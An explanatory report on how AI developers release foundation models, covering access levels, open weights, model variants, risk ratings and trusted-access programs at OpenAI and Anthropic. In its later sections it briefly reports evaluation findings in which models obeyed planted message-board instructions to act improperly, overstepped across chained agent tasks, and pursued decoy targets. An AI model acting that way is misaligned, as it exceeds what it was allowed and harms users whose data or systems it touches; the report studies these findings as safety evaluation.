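# How AI Developers Release Foundation Models: Variants, Hosted Access and Open Weights

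## What is released when an AI model is released

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses, from answering questions to writing software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, build these models and decide how others may use them. Some models run only on a provider's computers, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others are released as files that anyone can download. Developers also tend to offer several versions of each model, which differ in size, further training or safeguards. A reader told only that a company has "released a model" therefore doesn't know which version or which parts of it were released, or to whom.

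### From training data to product

The most important part of a model is its weights. Today's models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has that list and a fairly small program to run it has the model. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion of these learned numbers, or parameters. They come as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a post by the software developer Simon Willison.

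Developers produce a model's weights by running training code on training data. Inference code runs the finished model. A developer can publish the inference code and keep the training code private.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers turn raw data into a product. The developer collects text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and some harmful content. It then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor product because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

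To make the base model useful, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. All this later training, known as post-training, changes the same weights that pre-training produced. A base model and the chat model made from it can therefore be exactly the same size but behave very differently.

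Developers can also make cheaper models through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 overview by the analyst firm RedMonk, lists Google's Gemma as a distilled version of Gemini and Anthropic's Haiku as a distilled version of Opus. Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a competitor can try it on a model it can only query. Many developers forbid this in their terms of service, but that is a weaker barrier than keeping the weights private.

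Quantization stores each weight less precisely without changing the number of weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. The download averages about 4.5 bits per parameter. Lower precision saves memory and money but sometimes reduces performance.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications.

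A developer can build safeguards into a model's weights through training or add them to the service that hosts the model. Post-training can teach a model to decline dangerous requests, and a developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that in October 2026 Moonshot cut hacking data from its training data before it released the weights of its newest model. Safeguards in the service include filters on requests and answers, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and monitoring that lets a provider close an abusive account.

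Downloaded weights include only the safeguards built into the weights themselves. The provider's filters and account bans stay on its servers. A test of ChatGPT therefore measures the model together with the provider's systems around it, so the results can differ from a test of downloaded weights even if the weights are identical.

### GPT-2 and the origin of the debate

For years, researchers usually published their models. RedMonk's overview cites AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, both released with their weights. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs on a topic the user chose.

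OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared uses such as misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It did publish a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

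OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the smaller models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits before each increase in size.

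Outside partners did part of that analysis. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too unreliable to use on its own.

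When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and argued that the last increase in size made the model's output only slightly more credible. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could replicate a model even if it was not released. By then, other developers had put out larger language models.

It is hard to tell whether the delay achieved anything, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything on the first day. An absence of visible misuse could mean either that the precaution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was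 right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them up. The episode still gave developers a precedent for an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes that middle ground as a scale. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts model files, sorted the releases of generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. The examples below are newer than hers.

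| Level | What outsiders get | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except what the developer chooses to announce | The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps over time | Kimi K3.1 Pro, first through an API, then as a download |
| Hosted | An app or website for entering requests and reading results | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
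| API | An interface through which their own software can send requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Apertus, a Swiss language model from 2025 |

An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software send requests to another. A "hosted model" ordinarily means any model that runs on a provider's computers, which covers both the hosted and API levels of Solaiman's scale. She separates them because researchers can do more with an API. For example, outsiders used an evaluation tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. An API provider can also track users and limit their activity.

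The staged level differs from the other five in describing a sequence rather than a state. Its purpose has also shifted. OpenAI paused between versions of GPT-2 to study harms. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Moonshot's API on October 23, 2026, with full weights promised by November 4 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5. RedMonk says a gap of 10 to 14 days is typical for Chinese developers and thinks such delays now have commercial reasons far more often than safety reasons. Twelve days is little time for the kind of research Solaiman had in mind, which she expected to take at least weeks and sometimes years.

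Any staged release also depends on keeping the weights private in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer can also restrict access to approved people at the hosted, API and downloadable levels. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the provider can revoke an account. Solaiman calls it unreliable for downloads. An approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague, and the developer may never find out.

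Bengio and colleagues' 2026 table uses a revised, seven-row version of the scale. It leaves out staged release, splits API access by whether users can fine-tune the model, and splits the open end of the scale by licence. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, as fully open. The 2026 table lists it one row lower because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

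### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that.

The term "open source" comes from software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and an open source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it with few conditions. A developer who publishes only a model's weights limits how far others can study the model. They can run it and train it further, but the weights give little indication of what it learned from, and nobody can rebuild it from them. Even a more generous release can omit the training data. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published K3's weights, its code, some of its training infrastructure and an account of how it collected the training data, but not the data itself.

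Licences can also keep a model from counting as open source. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions and without training code, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source. Moonshot released its K2 model under the MIT licence, a standard open source licence, but added a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's terms are stricter. Licences can also differ within a model family. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open source licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

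Experts disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Open source licences rely on copyright, and it is legally uncertain whether copyright covers model weights at all. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation submitted a licence written for AI models to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves open source licences, and the discussion soon exceeded 90 messages.

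Sources also define "open" differently. RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" if it has an OSI-approved licence, even if its training data is secret, whereas Solaiman would class such a model as only downloadable. Figures for the share of models that are "open", such as RedMonk's 51% of the 96 it tracks, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Available is not the same as accessible

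Two years after her scale appeared, Solaiman returned to the subject with co-authors and corrected its emphasis. A release makes parts of a system available, argue Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, but available parts do nothing for people who lack the means to use them. They break access down along three axes:

- Resourcing covers the hardware and money that it takes to store, run or adapt a model.
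- Technical usability covers interfaces, the skill a user needs, and licence terms.
- Utility covers what a user can get out of the model once it runs, such as the languages it handles, whether it accepts images and how long an input can be.

Their comparison of Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4 shows how much availability and access can differ. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a version quantized to 8 bits takes at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. Running it at the original precision with the longest inputs takes twelve chips, which cost roughly $300,000 before servers and electricity. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-4, but OpenAI paid for the hardware, offered a simple chat window and charged software developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. GPT-4's listed languages also included Swahili,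 which was not among Llama's eight. These differences made GPT-4 much more accessible to a teacher in Nairobi, for example.

A would-be attacker with no technical training also gets more help from a chat window than from model weights he cannot run. However, the provider can monitor only the chat window.

Solaiman and colleagues call their cost figures broad approximations, and the hardware barrier is lower than it looks. One company with enough chips can host an open-weight model for thousands of customers, and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, can run on a personal computer. Frontier models have grown, though. Kimi K3's files are nearly four times the size of the 8-bit Llama's, and RedMonk considers the model impractical to run locally. But as chips get cheaper and compression improves, a model that few people can run in the year of its release may be usable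 by many a few years later. Its developer will have no control over this, because it cannot recall published weights.

A model can also be easy to use without letting users learn much about it. Someone using a chat window may mistake the effect of a filter for a property of the model, and the provider can replace the model without notice. A researcher who has downloaded the weights at least knows that the file has not changed, but may learn nothing about the data the model was trained on.

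Any form of release raises two questions. The first is how it affects risk, meaning who can now cause harm that they could not cause before, and whether anyone can still stop them. The second is whether outsiders can find out what the model is able to do, and whether their findings apply to the version people actually use.

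## How one base model becomes many releases

Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI released seven general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers can run them at several settings, and OpenAI updated some after launch. A "variant" is any of these releases, or the same model offered at a different setting or with different safeguards.

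### The kinds of variant

Size is the most familiar difference. A larger model does more arithmetic per word, so it costs more to run. A developer can make a smaller version by distilling the large model, cutting parts out of it, or training a small model from scratch on similar data. A small model trained from scratch has its own base model and shares data, methods and a brand name with the large one, but no weights.

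Specialized training changes a model's weights but usually not its size. The developer fine-tunes a general model on one field, as OpenAI did for programming with GPT-5.3-Codex and more recently for security with GPT-6 Cyber and biology with GPT-Rosalind-6. Developers keep some specialized variants private, such as the "helpful-only" versions they make to test for dangerous capabilities. These versions don't refuse requests, so refusals can't hide what the model can do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two of Astra's four scores on the hardest biology tests come from such a version.

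A reasoning setting does not change the model's weights. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the setting controls how much of this reasoning they do. Willison (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at five settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The choice greatly affects cost. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (November 2026) reports what each model's drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle cost. Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high and 88.71 cents at max. Sol's cost 13.69 cents at max, so the nominally cheaper model cost more at max than Astra did at high. These figures come from one drawing per setting, and the ratios would differ for other requests. Some testers treat each setting as a separate product. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* counts six "models" under each name.

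A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a hosted model. When a developer trains a model a little further, it can offer the result under a new identifier and keep the old version running for customers who depend on it. Providers often offer an undated name that points to the newest snapshot, so software that uses this name can switch to a different model without any change to its code.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a 4-bit quantized copy rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The weights of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which Willison runs on his laptop, would take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 13.5 at 4 bits.

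Outsiders also make variants. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune them, quantize them, or merge two fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights. They can publish a complete new set of weights or only an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to the original. These operations can be applied one after another. For example, someone might fine-tune a company's small model for medicine, and a hobbyist might then publish a 4-bit copy of that version. The company has no list of such derivatives and has tested none of them.

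### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI's model names indicate price tier better than they indicate which earlier model a release descends from. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of the GPT-5.6 series, with Terra below it for everyday work and Luna as the fast, cheap option. In September OpenAI added a new top model, Astra. GPT-6 Sol followed at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as the "efficient, versatile model for everyday work", which had been Terra's role in June.

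OpenAI is fairly open about how its models rank, publishing prices, risk ratings and side-by-side test results for several members of a family, but it is less open about how they descend from one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls Terra and Luna smaller models, but its training section covers them and Sol in the same general terms: varied data, filtering, then reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. That section has no parameter counts and no information on whether the three share a base model or whether OpenAI distilled the smaller two from Sol. The corresponding section on GPT-6 Astra is just as general.

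OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra is in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but that is no evidence that Terra came from Astra's weights. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back some large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra" and had restarted one on August 28. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be GPT-6 Astra's base model with more reinforcement learning, but that is a guess.

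A model's ancestry matters for safety because models can inherit flaws. If OpenAI distilled Luna from a larger model, a flaw in the larger model could also appear in Luna, and finding it in one would be a reason to check the other. Models that are trained separately from different base models are more likely to fail in different ways.

The risk ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide when a capability is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Another category, AI self-improvement,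 covers a model's ability to help build better AI. The ratings below for the GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's review of it, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Model | Date of rating (2026) | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | High | High | Below High |
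| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |

Sol's cybersecurity risk class rose from High to Critical in eight weeks, between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers who moved to the new version kept the same product name and paid the same price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

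### Why companies sell families

One simple reason developers release several models is that most requests don't need the best one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about one-fifth of the cost. OpenAI also said that many of its employees use Sol by default. OpenAI supplied these figures and chose which test to mention, and the gap between the two models is much wider on other work. Still, a company that sold only Astra would lose customers for whom Sol is good enough.

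Safeguards add to the cost of running the top model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, "with significant compute cost", and warned before launch that the checks could interrupt legitimate work. Less capable models can have lighter safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model. It said Sol and Terra are protected by a new type of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity as it generates text.

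Alibaba and Meta each offer both hosted and downloadable models under one brand. Alibaba's small Qwen models and its previous flagship, Qwen 3.8-Max, are downloadable, but its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, is available only as a hosted model. Qwen4-Max launched only weeks ago (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026), so Alibaba could still publish its weights. Meta, which let people download its Llama models, now withholds the weights of Muse Spark and publishes those of Muse Glimmer. Spark is a serious competitor to the top models. In early September, as Willison noted, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark 1.3 above GPT-6 Astra on its general index.

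Developers that release the weights of a small model but withhold those of their flagship probably have commercial reasons. A free small model gets programmers used to the company's tools, and outsiders improve it at their own expense. If the flagship's weights were public, a rival with enough chips could host it and undercut the company that paid for its training. A company worried about misuse would also withhold its strongest model, so outsiders can't tell the motive from the release pattern alone.

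A shared brand name is a poor guide to whether safety findings about one model apply to another. A study in which researchers downloaded a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and examined its internals provides very little evidence about Qwen4-Max, which they can only query.

### When are two releases the same model?

People use "the same model" in at least three senses. They may mean that the weights are identical, that the behavior is the same, or that the developer assesses the risk as the same. In practice, two releases are often the same in one sense but not in another.

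The strictest test of whether two models are the same is whether their weights are identical. It is also the easiest test to apply to downloaded models, since anyone can compare two files. A quantized copy fails because rounding changes nearly every number in the file, though most users would call a good 8-bit copy the same model and would struggle to tell it from the original in conversation. The test can also be too lenient, because the same weights can perform differently at different settings. GPT-6 Astra has identical weights at low and max reasoning effort, but it may fail a problem at one setting that it solves at the other. This is why OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's results as curves across reasoning effort and not as single scores.

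The software around a model can matter as much as the setting. A harness is the program that feeds a model its task, gives it tools and passes results back. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that OpenAI designed and 62.7% with the test's default harness. Willison explains that OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

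Comparing models by behavior is closer to what users care about, but nobody can observe everything a model does. Even with fixed weights, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each word partly at random. "The same behavior" therefore has to mean that rates of success, refusal and error match within some margin on some set of tests. A quantized copy can match the original's average score and still differ on rare requests that the tests don't contain, which may include the ones a safety team cares about most.

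An update under an unchanged name is the hardest case, because outsiders may not know that there are two versions to compare. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card on September 22. Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), subtitled "October 2026 update", with new sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), health answers and other behavior. Judging by the title, the names did not change, but this update was at least documented. Shortly after GPT-6.2 launched in November, Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers had complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If that is right, those reviews describe a version of GPT-6.2 that the public never used. Readers have no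 way to check this, and a false claim would be a convenient way to dismiss bad reviews.

Unannounced changes also make results harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns in its system cards that the figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published at launch. On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol pursued a decoy target instead of the assigned problem in 56% of runs of a hacking test. Three weeks later the figure was 59.6%, but OpenAI had revised the test in the meantime, so the difference may have nothing to do with the model.

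The remaining criterion is assessed risk, under which two releases are the same if they get the same rating. This helps in deciding what protection they need but does little to distinguish them, because a rating only shows which side of a threshold a model falls on. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are both rated High in cybersecurity, but on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 81.7% and Luna 43.4%.

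Two models can also pose the same level of risk in one field but not in another. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have identical ratings for cybersecurity and biology, so the framework gives no reason to guard one more tightly than the other against hackers. In AI self-improvement, Astra is rated High and Sol is not.

None of the three criteria works for every purpose. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment needs the same weights, the same reasoning setting and the same harness. A company that has built a product on a model needs only similar behavior on its own tasks, even if every weight has changed. The risk rating mainly helps people who decide on safeguards.

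### Seventy-two versions of one release

Suppose a developer offers a model in three sizes, each with four reasoning settings, and keeps three snapshots in use at once. It serves ordinary users with full safeguards and vetted users with some of them removed, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations, and a second harness would double the total to 144. These assumptions are modest, since Astra has at least five reasoning settings, and the total excludes quantized copies and versions made by outsiders.

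No developer tests all 72 configurations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. Repeating that search for all 72 configurations would take over 50 million GPU hours. Expert human testers are scarcer than chips, and they have little time when a model changes in the last week before launch. Developers therefore choose which configurations to test. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to forecast how often GPT-5.6 would break content rules in real use, but it did this only for Sol, although Terra and Luna launched with it.

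Whether the gaps matter depends on what the developer wants to infer. For dangerous capabilities, a developer can sensibly test the strongest configuration (the largest model at maximum effort with its safeguards off) and treat the result as a ceiling for the rest. This works well within the GPT-6 family on the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from recently disclosed flaws, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, Sol in at most 5.5% and Luna in none.

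OpenAI relied on this kind of ordering when it skipped a set of biology tests for Luna. The company has one group of tests for the High threshold and a harder group for Critical. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already fallen short of the Critical thresholds, so OpenAI decided that Luna didn't need the harder group. The ordering isn't perfectly reliable, since GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the more capable Astra on two of the four Critical tests. On one of those two, the threshold was 0.75 and neither model reached 0.47. On the other, which tests predictions of how well altered virus shells package their genetic material, the threshold was 0.60 and the best score was 0.534. Luna would have had to beat all its stronger relatives by a clear margin to change its rating, and nothing in its other results suggests that it would have. OpenAI's inference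 seems reasonable, mainly because the whole family scored some way below the Critical thresholds.

The ceiling argument also applies to safeguards. A filter can block a dangerous answer but can't make the model better at producing one, so a test without filters gives an upper limit rather than an estimate of what an ordinary user gets. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* that its results for Astra's attacks on recent flaws reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted security workers, not the default configuration.

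A model's tendencies are much harder to infer than its capabilities. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in which they could find a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by revealing private information. Among the runs in which the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the specified unauthorized action in 11%, while GPT-6 Astra and Luna never did. Testing only the largest and smallest models, Astra and Luna, would have missed this behavior in Sol, the middle one.

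New conditions can also reveal behavior that earlier tests did not cover. When OpenAI built dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, it repeated some of its tests in the new harness. Most results barely changed. For example, the safeguards blocked 92% of attempts at exploit development and simulated attacks in both harnesses. Because dots work through long chains of related tasks, OpenAI also wrote a test for that. Reviewers flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI thinks the same can happen in ordinary programming sessions with many instructions in a row.

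Newer snapshots also need their own behavior tests, because a model can improve overall while getting worse at something specific. GPT-6.2 was stronger than GPT-6 on most professional work, but OpenAI found before launch that it was less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI then adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz judged a partial fix. If OpenAI had assumed that the GPT-6 results applied to the new models because they were closely related, it would have missed the problem.

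## One model with different safeguards for different users

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable, which routes many questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and only organizations Anthropic has approved can use it. Developers call this practice of vetting certain users and then removing some safeguards for them "trusted access." OpenAI has similar programs but often trains a separate model for them.

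### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies, with no public version at first. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The program, Project Glasswing, lets companies use the model to look for weaknesses in important software before attackers find them. It began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and in June Anthropic added 150 more, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

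When Anthropic announced that expansion, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a company a week from launch presumably already had the safeguards running.

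Anthropic restricted Fable 5 in three areas using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag.

- In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover attacks in a broad sense, from scouting a target to moving through its network.
- In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. With Fable 5 it diverted most requests in both fields.
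- The classifiers also look for competitors' attempts to distill the model. Anthropic's concern is that the copy could have similar abilities and no safeguards.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on the same day to organizations that already had Mythos Preview, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a program for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic called both versions Mythos 5, so a security engineer and a virologist could each use Mythos 5 but face different restrictions.

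Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed in September and November. On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into the level called Specialized Access (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). Life scientists have a separate verification program. Anthropic has also updated its biology safeguards to reduce false positives (harmless requests that the classifiers flag).

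The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give some idea of how much performance ordinary users lose because of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than a percentage point. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists scores for Mythos but not for Fable, and the gap there is presumably much larger.

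Less capable models now need restrictions too. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which ranks below Fable in Anthropic's range, scored 67.6% without safeguards. So the Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos.

### Why Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing all requests and answers for 30 days, including those from business customers and those sent through other companies' platforms. A classifier judges a conversation as it happens, but an attacker can split a harmful job into many requests that each look innocent, and the pattern may be visible only when someone reviews them together later. Stored traffic also helps Anthropic study new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake.

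Companies that send confidential material to a model dislike the policy. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It has since loosened the rule. A planned system will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. For now, Anthropic is less able to spot an attack spread over many requests from those customers.

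### OpenAI trains separate models for vetted users

Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security work, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without the filters that block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained further for cybersecurity.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out sensitive requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. Removing filters made almost no difference because the model itself refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, completed 95.0%. The test was built from sensitive requests, so its results are weak evidence of how the models handle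 the routine defensive tasks that Daybreak Blue is for.

The extra training also changed the model's skills. On one test, ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It was worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. Tests of Sol therefore don't reliably show what GPT-5.6-Cyber can do. Anthropic has less of this problem because Mythos and Fable share a model, so a capability test of Mythos also gives an upper limit for Fable. But any refusals Anthropic trains into the shared model also affect vetted defenders, so it probably has to rely more on classifiers.

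OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can be made stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorized security research, followed on November 5. OpenAI gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. By OpenAI's count, the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). Much of that increase may come from Astra rather than the specialized training. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

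OpenAI's biology models, the GPT-Rosalind series, also have extra training. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was derived from GPT-5.5 and had comparable abilities outside biology, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI first limited the series to a research preview, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on October 30.

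| Version | Who can use it | Difference from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | This is the public version |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved security teams and life scientists | Same underlying model, fewer restrictions in the user's field |
| GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Same model, safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, later all of them | Further training for security research |
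| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Eligible life science organizations | Further training for biology |

Approval for Daybreak Red can later cover a more capable model, because OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists an undated name for the company's current cybersecurity model.

### The argument for tiers

The case for trusted access depends on four premises:

1. The capability helps defenders and researchers, and it would be dangerous in the hands of some other people.
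2. The developer can tell the two groups apart.
3. The safeguards hold for everyone outside the program.
4. Approved users get a head start and make use of it.

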